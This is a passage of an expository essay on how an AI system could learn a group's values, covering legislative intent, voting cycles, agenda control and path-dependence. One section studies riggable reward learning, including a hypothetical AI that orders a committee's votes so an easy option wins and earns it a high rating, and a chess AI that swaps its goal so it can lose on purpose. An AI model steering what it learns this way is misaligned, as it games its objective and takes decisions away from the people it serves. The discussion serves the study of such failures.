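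The group's attitudes still come from its members, but they don't match the members' attitudes question by question. Suppose the court uses the premise-based procedure, and judge 2 had instead accepted that there was a contract and denied that there was a breach, as judge 1 does. The judges would still vote two to one against liability, but the court would now find that there was no breach, so the defendant would not be liable. An AI that knew only how each judge voted on liability could not work out the court's position on it. It would need to know the judges' views on the contract and the breach, and the procedure for combining them.

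Individualists reply that this shows only that groups use complicated procedures. Fourie traces one version of the dispute to Peter French and Manuel Velasquez, who wrote about corporations. French argued that a company's organisational chart and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the company itself. Velasquez answered that actions always originate in the members, and that the company merely carries out and shapes their intentions. He held that beliefs and purposes literally exist only in conscious minds, so when we say that a company wants something, we are drawing an analogy with a person or following a legal rule that we treat the company as if it had a mind.

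An AI doesn't have to settle this dispute to learn what a court has decided. Velasquez could accept that the court found the defendant liable, and that this finding differs from what most of the judges believe. The dispute matters more if group agency is supposed to help the AI infer how a committee would answer a question it hasn't considered. A person who has never thought about a question may be disposed to answer it in a particular way. A committee may have such a disposition too, but it depends on the members' views and the committee's procedures. Calling the committee an agent therefore gives the AI no extra information about a new question, though it does give the AI a reason to take the committee's earlier decisions seriously, even when most current members disagree with one of them.

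### Congress as a "they"

Because the words of a statute are often not enough, courts were trying to learn the purposes of legislatures long before anyone tried to build a value learner. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires the US president to stop using armed forces in hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks that declaration permits a new war today, because readers understand that Congress was trying to limit what a president may do without its approval.

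In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that it makes no sense to talk of a legislature's intent, because Congress is a "they" and not an "it". The first part of his argument, as Doerfler reconstructs it, resembles Riker's in holding that majorities may cycle, so a bill may pass because of who set the agenda. The second part is that even members who vote the same way may have different reasons. One might support a health policy because it will work, and another because it won't work but will make Congress look busy. The individual legislators would then have intents, but the legislature would have no single intent.

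Lupia and McCubbins reply in *Lost in Translation* that Shepsle and others read far too much into Arrow's theorem. The theorem doesn't show how often a rule will fail, so it cannot support Shepsle's claim that incoherence will "often" leave a legislature without a best option. This reply is correct and fits the evidence that majorities rarely cycle in elections, though there is less evidence about legislatures.

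Lupia and McCubbins go too far in the other direction, however, when they write that Arrow's theorem allows all his other conditions to hold at all but one of the possible profiles. The theorem implies that the conditions cannot all hold at every profile, but a failure at only one may not be enough. With two voters and three options, for example, any rule that meets the other conditions at all profiles but one still has a dictator at those profiles.

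Their second reply concerns models in which majorities can move endlessly from one policy to another. In these models, changing a policy takes no time or effort, and legislators know exactly what each policy will do. Real legislators have limited time and are unsure about the consequences, so they may leave a policy alone even if a majority would prefer another. For example, in the earlier table of utilities, minister 2 gains only 0.1 when defence replaces tax cuts. If reopening the budget lowers each minister's utility by 0.15, minister 2 won't support the change, and tax cuts stay in place. Majorities would still replace defence with health and health with tax cuts, so the committee ends up with tax cuts wherever it starts.

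This gives a stable outcome, but one less closely tied to the committee's values than Lupia and McCubbins suggest. They argue that shared limits on time and knowledge also shape what people intend, so a stable decision may reflect a collective intent. But if the cost rises to 0.25, replacing defence with health is no longer worthwhile for minister 3, and defence becomes stable as well. The committee then keeps either defence or tax cuts, whichever it adopted first. If an AI found defence in the budget and inferred that the ministers preferred it to the alternatives, it would be wrong, even though the committee had settled on defence.

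A simpler reply to the argument from cycles is that preferences and intentions are different. A preference compares options, whereas an intention commits someone to doing something. The three ministers have no coherent majority ranking, but if they pass a resolution to build a hospital and sign the contract, the committee intends to build a hospital. Similarly, a person who wavered between three holidays and then booked one intends to take that holiday. So even if Shepsle is right about a legislature's preferences, the legislature may still have intentions.

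### Who can speak for the body

Doerfler agrees that Shepsle's argument fails, but still concludes that Congress has almost no intentions. He relies on philosophical work about acting together, which holds that matching individual intentions are not enough for a shared one. If two strangers walk side by side through a park, each intends to walk, but those intentions don't add up to a joint walk. To walk together, each must intend that *they* walk, know that the other intends it too, and try to coordinate with the other.

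A group's members don't need matching intentions about the details either. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the company's general counsel. Doerfler thinks Congress lacks this kind of delegation. Its members let committees and staff write bills, but he finds no shared intention to treat the drafters' understanding of a bill as authoritative. If members amend the bill on the floor, Congress has no mechanism for reconciling what the committee meant with what the amendments' sponsors meant.

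He makes exceptions for intentions that Congress has formally adopted. The Dictionary Act sets default meanings for words in federal law, so when Congress writes "person", it normally intends to include corporations. House and Senate rules also forbid the committee that reconciles their versions of a bill from changing wording that both chambers have agreed on. If the final wording differs anyway, a reader can usually infer that Congress did not intend to change the substance.

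Beyond such cases, Doerfler recommends treating legislative intent as a useful fiction. Readers imagine that one person wrote the statute and ask what they would infer about that person from the text and from information that both legislators and citizens could be expected to have. This is a workable way to read a statute, but it doesn't reveal an intention that Congress already had, and two sensible readers might draw different conclusions about the imaginary author.

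A committee of three ministers can form a shared intention more easily than Congress can. The ministers can each intend that the committee fund a hospital, tell one another so, and coordinate their plans. They can also pass a resolution authorising the chair to settle the details. The AI could then learn where the committee intends to build the hospital by asking the chair, even if the other two ministers have never considered the location.

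The ministers might also tell the AI to settle the details itself. If Doerfler's account of delegation is right, the AI's choice could then count as the committee's intention, just as the general counsel's does. But the committee would have had no view on where to put the hospital until the AI chose a site, so there was no intention for the AI to discover. Any site within its instructions would have been an equally good answer. A value learner with this much discretion could never be wrong about the committee's intention on the point, which is a reason to limit what committees delegate to it.

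### More records do not settle what counts

Perhaps courts just need better evidence of what legislators think. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman collected some by surveying 137 congressional staff who help draft legislation. Their results suggest that staff consider committee reports at least as important as the text of a bill in shaping how legislators understand it.

In *Inside Congress's Mind*, Manning (2015) accepts that these findings are informative but denies that they reveal what Congress intended. Legislators may rely on the report to learn what they are voting for, but they vote on the text. Surveys can't settle whether the report, the text or the underlying deal counts as Congress's decision, because that choice depends on views about what a legislature is for and how far judges should go in completing its work.

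Manning also shows that textualists and many purposivists share doubts about legislative intent. *Textualists* ask how a reasonable person would read the words of a statute, while *purposivists* ask what policy it was meant to serve. An influential version of purposivism tells judges to presume that legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. Neither school claims to have found out what members of Congress actually thought about a hard case. Textualists think that sticking to the words protects the compromises legislators made, while purposivists think that judges respect a legislature more by advancing its policies.

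An AI with a complete archive of the ministers' emails, drafts and private conversations faces the same choice. It might discover that minister 2 agreed to a resolution only because minister 1 had promised to support a new airport. But whether the airport is part of what the committee decided depends on whether unrecorded bargains count, and reading more emails won't answer that. The AI also has reason to be careful with records that the whole committee did not adopt. Some of the congressional staff in the survey said that they used committee reports to include things they had failed to get into the statute, to keep important supporters happy. An AI that gave such documents the same weight as the statute would help the people who had lost the argument over its text.

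### Learning the rulebook

Most governments and legislatures have already partly settled how to combine their members' views. Their constitutions, statutes or standing orders specify who may vote, what majority is needed and which documents bind the body. An AI serving such a body can learn the rule the body uses and treat the results as the body's decisions. It doesn't have to find the ideal aggregation rule, which Arrow's theorem suggests does not exist.

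Suppose that, under the three ministers' standing orders, the committee's priorities are whatever it last approved in a written resolution. In March it approved defence first, health second and tax cuts third. The AI now has a target that passes all three tests. The ranking exists, only the latest resolution counts, and the AI would find the same resolution however it worded its questions. The ministers' preferences may still form a cycle, and the March result may have depended heavily on the order of the votes. But the AI doesn't have to choose that order, because the votes have already been taken.

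William Riker objected to this kind of answer in 1980. Before his attack on legislative intent, Shepsle had argued that rules and committees keep legislatures from cycling. Riker replied that legislators choose the rules too. If a rule produces an outcome that a majority dislikes, the losers have a reason to change the rule, so any instability in the group's preferences about policy will reappear in its preferences about procedure.

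Riker's objection is serious for a theory of why politics is stable, but it matters less for an AI that has to act this week, because the AI only needs a rule that is in force now. Constitutions also make some rules deliberately hard to change, for example by requiring two-thirds majorities. The objection would matter more if the AI had to predict what the committee would endorse in ten years, since the voting rule might have changed by then.

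The written rules may also leave out part of the procedure. Doerfler mentions the custom that allows a US senator to block certain judicial nominees from the senator's own state. No statute or formal rule of procedure creates this power, but senators treat the custom as binding. An AI that read only the rulebook would expect the Senate to confirm some nominees who will never get a vote. The AI would have to learn such customs from members' behavior, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the written rules were supposed to remove.

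A rule can also be in force without being fair. If a constitution gives all power to one general, an AI can learn the government's official decisions very accurately while learning very little about what the rest of the cabinet wants.

### Questions the body has never decided

The institutional answer works best on questions that a body has already settled, but an AI adviser is more useful on new ones.

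Earlier decisions sometimes seem to imply an answer without settling it. For example, a party that has promised lower taxes and more defence spending, and has ruled out borrowing, seems committed to cutting other spending, but its leaders could withdraw one of the promises instead. The three decisions show that the party must give something up, but not what. An AI that reported "the party wants to cut other spending" would be making that choice for the party.

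In other cases, the earlier decisions are too general to settle the matter. Ferejohn, in *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, considers the American social security programme, which Congress created in 1935 and later revised several times. Some Republicans proposed adding private, individually owned accounts. Supporters could present the accounts as a better way to keep the old promise of a secure retirement, while opponents could argue that the accounts would break that promise because they didn't guarantee enough security. Both sides were arguing about what Congress was already committed to.

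Ferejohn takes this as a sign that a legislature can be a continuing agent that makes plans. A statute is an incomplete plan, and later members have reasons to fill it in consistently, much as someone who has decided to go on holiday has a reason to book a hotel in the right country. They can abandon the plan, but doing so is a serious step. He adds that people subject to a law deserve a better explanation than that a majority happened to vote for it, and that a coherent public purpose could provide one.

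His account explains why past commitments should influence an AI's advice. If the AI suggested ending public pensions, it ought to say that this would reverse a policy Congress has maintained since 1935. But the account doesn't show that Congress had an answer about private accounts before it considered them. The commitment to retirement security rules out some options and leaves others open. The public's need for a coherent purpose gives legislators a reason to develop one, but it doesn't show that they already have.

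The AI could instead ask what the legislature *would have* decided if it had considered the question, a test that judges sometimes use. Arrow's theorem is a problem for this test, even if we accept that intentions differ from preferences. The legislature's decision can serve as its intention when it has voted on a question, but if it never considered the question, the AI has to construct a decision from the members' preferences, which may not yield a single answer.

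In the ministers' cycle, the AI would have to make assumptions about strategic voting. Suppose the committee has never ranked health, defence and tax cuts, and minister 1, as chair, would choose the order of the votes. The chair could start with defence against tax cuts, which makes health, the chair's favourite, the final winner if everyone votes sincerely. But minister 2 ranks health last and might anticipate this. By voting for tax cuts in the first round, minister 2 can make them win that round and then beat health. Even if the AI knew the rules and all three rankings, its answer would still depend on how strategically it expected minister 2 to vote.

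A guess of this kind may be a good forecast of a vote, and a minister preparing for a meeting might find it useful. But the committee hasn't yet adopted the predicted result. If the ministers have clear majority preferences, or if every likely agenda would lead to the same winner, the AI can make the forecast with some confidence. Otherwise it should tell the committee that the question is open and ask for a decision.

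### Learning values from law

Some people who work on AI safety propose a more ambitious version of the institutional answer, in which AI systems learn society's values from law, including statutes, regulations, contracts and court decisions. An AI would use law as information about what people want, whether or not anyone could punish it for breaking the law. Advocates argue that law is the only legitimate source of society's values, because democratic procedures for making it already exist and people widely accept them.

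The proposal has strengths. Legal systems have spent centuries dealing with instructions that don't cover every case. No contract can cover everything that might go wrong, so courts fill the gaps with general standards, such as the duty of a *fiduciary* (a trustee or financial adviser, for example) to act in the client's interest. Thousands of decisions show how judges have applied such standards to particular facts and why. An AI could learn from these decisions to predict how a court would judge a new case, and lawyers could check its predictions. The decisions would be a better guide than a list of abstract principles. Legislatures and courts also keep revising the law, so the AI could keep up with some changes in what people accept.

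However, an AI can't learn society's values from legal texts without first deciding how to read them. The textualists and purposivists whom Manning describes sometimes reach different results from the same statute. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether health insurance exchanges "established by the State" included those run by the federal government. If developers train an AI on the opinions of judges from both schools, it may learn how often each side wins. That would help it forecast judgments, but it would not show which reading better expresses what society values. The training procedure would also decide how much weight each school received, the same problem that arises when a reward model pools the ministers' comparisons.

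The law can also be a poor record of a society's values. Legislatures have passed laws that most people later considered deeply unjust, and some laws remain in force only because nobody has found time to repeal them. An AI that treated every valid law as expressing current values would be slow to notice when those values changed. It would also need to decide what to do when laws conflict between two countries or two levels of government in the same country.

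A committee's resolution, a party's manifesto and the result of an advisory referendum can all be legitimate evidence of what a body or its voters want without having the force of law, so it is too strong to call law the only legitimate source. Much of the law also settles who may decide something and leaves the decision to them. An AI serving the three ministers could learn from the law that parliament must approve their spending, that none of them may spend the money on a relative's company, and that they may put health, defence or tax cuts first, but not which of these they ought to put first.

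## Why can the order of decisions change what a group endorses?

A committee's standing orders can give an AI a definite resolution to learn, but the same ministers might have adopted a different one under the same rules if they had voted in another order. A decision is *path-dependent* if its outcome depends on the order in which the group takes up questions, with members' initial views held fixed.

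The ministers' run-off has already produced two different winners, and the remaining order of votes produces a third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health against defence | Health | Health against tax cuts | Tax cuts |
| Defence against tax cuts | Defence | Defence against health | Health |
| Tax cuts against health | Tax cuts | Tax cuts against defence | Defence |

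If everyone votes sincerely, the item that enters last wins. A chair who wants defence to win only has to hold it back until the second vote, and doesn't need to persuade anyone. Political scientists call this power *agenda control*.

### How far an agenda can lead

With three items, the worst the chair can do is pick the committee's least sensible item. Budgets allow finer choices, which gives the chair more room to steer the outcome. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) treated policies as points on a map, with, say, health spending on one axis and defence spending on the other. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy lies closer to it. McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other, unless some policy can survive a majority vote against every other.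 Such a policy almost never exists when there are two or more dimensions. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

Lupia and McCubbins give an example with three members, whose ideal points are (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 0). Policy starts at (0, 0), and the chair makes three proposals in turn.

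| Policy | Distance from member 1's ideal | Distance from member 2's ideal | Distance from member 3's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| First proposal (−1.9, 1.9) | 1.90 | 1.90 | 4.34 |
| Second proposal (0.5, 3.8) | 4.55 | 1.87 | 4.09 |
| Third proposal (0.6, −3.7) | 4.52 | 5.73 | 3.96 |

Members 1 and 2 pass the first proposal, members 2 and 3 the second, and members 1 and 3 the third. Each proposal moves policy slightly closer to what its two supporters want, but after all three pass, every member is much worse off than at the start. If an AI saw only the final policy and inferred that the committee preferred it to the original, it would be wrong about all three members.

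The chair can do this only if several conditions hold, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The chair must know everyone's preferences, and members must vote for a proposal even when they barely prefer it. Members must also vote sincerely, which is most natural if the chair reveals one proposal at a time. The chair must be free to make as many proposals as needed, and to bring in the existing policy at the beginning rather than the end.

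Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally breaks the last of these conditions by including the existing policy in the final vote. The chair can then replace it only with a policy that beats it directly, which rules out the third proposal above. If the ministers followed this procedure and defence were the current priority, their chair could replace it with health, which beats it, but not with tax cuts, which lose to it.

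Even without that procedure, majorities pull policy towards the centre. Feld and his co-authors measure this pull with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the members' ideal points on either side. When the yolk is small, leading a group far from the centre takes a long series of proposals that jump back and forth across the map. In the example, the yolk's radius is about 0.83, which is large compared with the distances from its centre to the members' ideal points, which range from 1.2 to 2.2. Three members who disagree in different directions are therefore much easier to lead far from the centre than a large assembly whose members are spread evenly around it.

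The costs of change that Lupia and McCubbins emphasise can stop the chair here too. Suppose that adopting a new policy costs each member as much as moving 0.6 further from their ideal. The closest two ideal points are 2.83 apart, so no policy can be within 1.41 of both. At least one member of any majority would therefore gain no more than 0.59 by leaving the starting policy. This is less than 0.6, so the chair's first proposal fails.

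Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose all three ministers became so unsure of what tax cuts would do that they ranked them last. Health would then beat defence by two to one and tax cuts by three to none, and the cycle would disappear.

These replies make it unlikely that real committees move through the whole range of possible policies. But as with the ministers' budget, costs can protect more than one policy. With a cost of 0.6, (0, 1) is as safe from challenge as (0, 0).

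### When earlier decisions bind later ones

A chair who controls an agenda chooses which options are voted on against each other. Governments also decide separate questions over months, and an answer in January can limit the answers they can consistently give in April. List (2002) analyses this kind of sequence in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*.

The model has an agent, which may be a person or a group, and a list of logically connected propositions. The agent starts with an *initial disposition* on each proposition, which is the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. For a group, this might be the majority's view. A *decision-path* is the order in which the agent considers the propositions.

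At each step, the agent checks whether its earlier decisions imply that the new proposition is true or false. If they do, it accepts the implication, whatever its disposition was. Otherwise, it follows its disposition. List calls this the *priority-to-the-past* rule. The final set of decisions is always consistent, because the agent never accepts anything that contradicts what it has already accepted.

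Suppose three members of a government must decide whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that the budget can cover two of the increases, but that all three would require higher taxes.

| | More for education | More for health care | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
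| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's views are consistent. If the government considers taxes in January, it unanimously rejects an increase. It then approves more money for education in February and for health care in March. In April, two of the three members favour more money for defence, but the government rejects the increase because it can no longer pay for it without reversing its decision on taxes.

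Now suppose the government votes on the three spending questions first. Each spending increase passes by two votes to one. The government has then committed itself to spending that requires higher taxes, so it raises them even though every member opposes this.

There are 24 possible orders, and in each of them the group ends up going against the majority on the last question. Six orders lead the group to reject more spending on education, six on health care and six on defence, while the other six lead it to raise taxes. Each of the first three results matches one member's complete programme. For example, rejecting more spending on defence gives member 1 everything he wants. No member's programme includes the tax rise.

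The order would still matter if the government could revise its earlier decisions. List mentions a "priority-to-the-present" rule, under which the agent follows its disposition on the new question and revises something earlier. In April the government would approve the money for defence, but it would have to withdraw the money for education or health care, or raise taxes. Someone would have to choose which earlier decision to reverse. There are also reasons to treat earlier decisions as binding. Courts follow precedent so that people can rely on it, a government that drops its promises loses credibility, and a half-built hospital is expensive to cancel.

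### One inconsistent person

The same thing can happen to a single person. List imagines someone who finds each of these claims plausible when he considers it by itself:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
- If it does, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

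If he starts with freedom and what it implies, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable. He still accepts that it reduces crime, so he has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime and what it implies, he concludes that national service is justifiable. He then accepts that freedom would rule it out, so he has to give up the claim about freedom. His inferences are valid in both cases, and he has the same information in each.

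He could also accept first that national service is justifiable and then that young people should be free, but he would have to reject the idea that one rules out the other. An AI that interviewed him could therefore get at least three different accounts of his values by asking the same five questions in different orders.

The person's own dispositions contradict one another, and he could notice this and decide what to change. No member of the government has anything to correct, because the contradiction appears only when the majority's views are compared with one another, as in the doctrinal paradox.

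### What List proved

List's central theorem applies to both people and groups. Two orders of decisions can lead to opposite answers to a question if and only if the agent's starting attitudes are inconsistent in that one consistent set of them implies "yes" and another consistent set implies "no".

Order can change the outcome when some of the agent's starting attitudes imply "yes" to a question and others imply "no", because the attitudes it takes up first commit it to an answer. In the government example, the majorities for the three spending increases imply higher taxes, while the unanimous vote against higher taxes implies the opposite. If the starting attitudes are all consistent, order cannot change the outcome, because the agent accepts only what it was already disposed to accept and what follows from that.

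Consistency alone still allows a weaker kind of path-dependence, in which the group decides a question under one order but leaves it open under another. Suppose a committee is disposed to accept that the hospital's roof is unsafe and that unsafe roofs need repair this year, but is not disposed to accept or reject that the hospital's roof needs repair this year. If this last question comes up first, the committee reaches no verdict. If it comes up last, the committee must say yes, because its earlier decisions imply that answer. List proved that an agent with consistent attitudes also avoids this weaker path-dependence if and only if it is disposed to accept everything its other attitudes imply.

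A careful enough person can meet these requirements, but a group may not be able to. Building on his impossibility result with Pettit, List proved that no method of combining members' views can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and completeness while guaranteeing that the order of decisions won't affect the result. Completeness here means that the process gives a verdict on every proposition. Under any method that meets these three conditions, some combination of consistent members will give the group incoherent attitudes, so different orders can produce different outcomes. The theorem doesn't imply that every group faces the problem, or that most do.

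It also relies on systematicity, which List builds into his definition of an aggregation function. A court that uses the premise-based procedure breaks this requirement, and if its premises are independent, it can avoid contradictory outcomes. But treating some propositions as premises amounts to deciding them first, and List allows that a decision-path may represent logical priority rather than order in time. The court has therefore fixed the path, and a litigant could still ask why it chose that one.

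### Ways out for a group

List considers what happens when a group drops each of the three conditions.

Dropping completeness lets the group require more than a majority. If the government accepts only what all three members accept, it rules out higher taxes and agrees that it cannot afford all three increases without them. The order of questions cannot change this result, but the government still has no spending plan. A larger group can use a threshold below unanimity. With *m* separate questions, the group cannot contradict itself if it accepts only propositions that more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of its members support. The government has five questions, counting the link between spending and taxes, so a cabinet of twenty would need 17 votes for each decision, and any four members could block one. Even with this threshold, the weaker kind of path-dependence could remain.

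Dropping anonymity allows a dictator. If member 2 decides everything, the government spends more on education and defence and leaves health care and taxes unchanged, whatever the order of the decisions. This works only because member 2's views are consistent, and it ignores the other two members.

The most promising option is to restrict the views that members may hold, or to rely on their happening to hold suitable ones. Unidimensional alignment, which means that the members can be lined up in the way the three judges could not, is enough to stop the order from mattering. List describes a government of five in which two members want all three spending increases and higher taxes, one wants more for education and health care only, one wants more for education only, and one wants none of the changes. A majority then favours more for education and health care and opposes the other two changes.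 These are also the middle member's views, and the government will reach them whatever order it decides in.

Members can disagree strongly and still fit this pattern, as long as they disagree along a single dimension, such as how much the state should do. A cabinet may not fit it if its members split over taxes according to their views on the size of government, but over hospitals according to region.

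### Members who misreport

A fixed order prevents the chair from rearranging the agenda, but members can still exploit it by voting insincerely. Suppose the government takes up taxes, education, health care and defence, in that order, and member 3 wants increases for both health care and defence but cares most about defence. If she votes sincerely, the health care increase passes and the defence increase fails. If she votes against the health care increase, it loses by two to one, and the government can then afford the defence increase, which has a majority.

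Path-dependence can therefore do harm even in a government that always uses the same order. List proved a partial converse, that no member can gain by misreporting if every order would give the same outcome. This result assumes that extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it and that members never prefer an outcome that is further from their own views.

Voters can also have reason to misreport their preferences outside List's model. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, accepts any rankings and has at least three possible winners, it is either a dictatorship or gives some voter a reason to misreport in at least one case.

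For example, suppose minister 3 actually ranks tax cuts first, defence second and health third. The committee votes first between health and defence, then between the winner and tax cuts. If everyone votes sincerely, defence wins both votes. But if minister 3 claims to prefer health to defence, health wins the first vote and then loses to tax cuts, his favourite.

The rankings that he and his colleagues have now reported are the same ones that form the original cycle. So an AI that finds a cycle might have found a real one, or a clear majority for defence that one minister is hiding. It can't tell which from the ranking he reports. It might be able to tell from his past votes, if he cast them when he had nothing to gain, or from a private interview. But a minister who expects the AI's report to influence the budget has the same reason to mislead the AI as to mislead his colleagues.

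### What the record leaves out

An AI that learns from a government's decisions sees only the results of the order in which they were made. If List's government took up spending first, its archive contains three spending increases and a tax rise. An AI that used inverse reinforcement learning might well conclude that the government wanted a larger state and was willing to pay for it, even though no member wanted that.

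If the records also included the date of each decision and each member's views on every question, the AI could work out what would have happened in the other 23 orders. It would find that each spending increase passes in 18 of the 24 orders, and that taxes stay the same in 18. For the government of five, it would find the same outcome in all 24. An AI that ran this check could report which of a body's decisions depend on the order in which it considered the questions.

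A decision that depends on the order in which questions were settled may still be the right one to follow. A parliament might settle total spending before dividing it because it thinks limits should be set before claims on the money are considered. List points out that some subjects have a natural order like this. But the order needs a justification because it helped decide the result, and an AI shouldn't assume the members would have wanted the same result under a different order.

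### An AI that chooses the order

An AI that gathers the ministers' views also has to put its questions in some order. Suppose it runs the votes itself and takes the items alphabetically. The first vote is then between defence and health, so tax cuts win the budget, even though the AI had no motive to favour them.

An AI with a motive to influence what it learns is more worrying. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. Developers usually separate the two, for example by training a reward model before using it to train a language model. A system that does both at once may be able to influence what it learns. If it can, it has a reason to learn a goal that is easy to achieve.

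The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. The child's options depend on what it knows about its parents.

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | It reveals an answer that was already settled |
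| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | It leaves the chances at 50 per cent each, but decides the matter if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | It gives the child whichever goal it likes |

Armstrong and his co-authors call the learning process *uninfluenceable* in the top row, because the goal is a fact about the world and the child's actions only provide evidence of it. In the bottom row it is *riggable*. To define the difference, let *h* be a complete history of actions and answers, and let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible goals after that history, weighted by how likely the process then makes each one. The process is *unriggable* if the sum over all histories of

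*P*(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π that the learner could follow, and remains so from any point the learner might reach. The learner then cannot push the result in either direction on average.

A riggable learner may accept a guaranteed loss in order to get the goal it prefers. Suppose the child loses 2 points by reaching the mother and none by reaching the father. The child asks the mother, becomes a banker and ends up with 8 points instead of 1. Yet whichever career is right, the child would have had 2 more points in it without asking the mother.

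The middle row is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, so other kinds of manipulation are still possible. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will aim for the other side to win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white stays at one half. The AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

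A committee whose members disagree is like the parents in the bottom row. Suppose the AI knows the three ministers' rankings, arranges the votes, and earns a high rating if it delivers the winning item on time. Tax cuts need only a short bill, while a hospital takes years. The AI can get the committee to choose tax cuts by holding the vote between health and defence first. It does this without lying to anyone or changing anyone's mind, and it reports the result accurately.

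If the members' views give the same result in every order, the AI's choice of order reveals that result without influencing it. The AI could still influence the result in other ways, such as by changing what the ministers think.

Armstrong and his co-authors also propose a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The AI aims for whatever it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For the committee, the default might be the order of business in the standing orders, with no AI involved. The AI would gain nothing by rearranging the votes, since its target would stay the same. But it would have to estimate what the ministers would have done under the default, and someone would have to choose that default. If the chair writes the standing orders, the chair could still influence what the AI aims for.

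### People who steer what the AI learns

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers how people might manipulate an AI that acts on a society's combined values. Building such an AI requires choosing whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them. Its designers can bias each choice, for example by counting only their allies, asking loaded questions, or drawing groups of voters to suit themselves. Once the AI is running, outsiders can change who is left to be counted or what those people believe. In Baum's extreme case, someone kills everyone with rival values, and an AI that follows the values of the living will then act on the killer's values.

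On a committee, the equivalents are usually milder. For example, if a prime minister replaces minister 3 with someone who shares minister 1's ranking, a majority will rank health above both other items.

List's example of a government suggests that someone could manipulate how an AI combines values after the system is running. A chair who moves the tax vote from January to April gets a tax rise without changing the rule or any member's views. Checking the AI's design for bias would not reveal this kind of manipulation. Baum lists no way to manipulate the combination of values at this stage, because he treats any change to how values are combined as a change of design.

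Baum uses "manipulation" to mean any action that changes the combined values in the direction the actor wants. This includes teaching ethics, which he thinks is usually good. An AI therefore needs a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Baum argues that it can't derive this standard from the combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are. The ministers have the same problem if they try to vote on the order of their votes. Each prefers the order that leads to their favourite item, and their preferences over the three orders form the same cycle as their preferences over the items.

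They could draw the order by lot so that nobody, including the chair and the AI, chooses it. For the three ministers, this gives each item a one-third chance, the same as the maximal lottery. But List's government would have a one-in-four chance of raising taxes against the wishes of every member. It would do better to exclude that outcome first and then draw lots among the three remaining programmes.

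## Does deliberation give a group a clearer target?

Drawing lots or fixing an order of votes takes the ministers' views as they are. But ministers usually argue before they vote, and some change their rankings during the discussion. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, observes that political philosophers widely accept that democracy needs reasoned discussion as well as voting, while formal theorists have mostly studied how to combine opinions. Discussion would greatly help a value learner if it reliably turned a cyclic profile into one with a clear majority ranking.

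Discussion might lead the ministers to agree on the answer. They might still disagree about the answer but agree on what the issue is about, which List calls *meta-agreement*. Or their views might change but leave the committee as incoherent as before.

In 1986 the philosopher Jon Elster described the most hopeful view of deliberation, in which rational discussion tends to produce unanimous preferences and the group needs no aggregation rule. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) reply in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that unanimity is unattainable in any sizeable population. Three ministers might occasionally reach it, but an AI's designers can't count on that.

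### Agreeing on what the issue is about

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can prevent majority cycles without producing consensus. The participants agree on a common dimension, such as a trade-off between cost and the environment, and on the order of the options along it. For example, coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Each person then has a favorite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. People who care most about cost rank coal first, then gas, then wind, while people who care most about the environment rank them in the reverse order. Majorities cannot cycle when everyone's preferences are single-peaked in this way, even if some people have opposite rankings.

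This would work for the three ministers. If they agree that the budget is about how much the state should do, with defence in the middle, minister 3 has to move defence above health. As before, that change makes defence the winner. No minister has given up their first choice, but the ministers could have agreed on a different dimension.

| What the ministers agree the issue is about | Order along the line | Who changes their ranking | Majority winner |
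|---|---|---|---|
| How much the state should do | Health, defence, tax cuts | Minister 3 moves defence above health | Defence |
| How soon voters would notice the benefit | Tax cuts, health, defence | Minister 2 moves health above tax cuts | Health |
| How much of the money would stay in the country | Health, tax cuts, defence | Minister 1 moves tax cuts above defence | Tax cuts |

Each dimension breaks the cycle, but each produces a different winner, the item in the middle of that dimension. A minister who frames the discussion therefore has much the same power as a chair who orders the votes. Once the ministers agree on a dimension, their committee has a single majority ranking. Whether that ranking existed before the discussion depends on whether they could just as easily have agreed on a different dimension.

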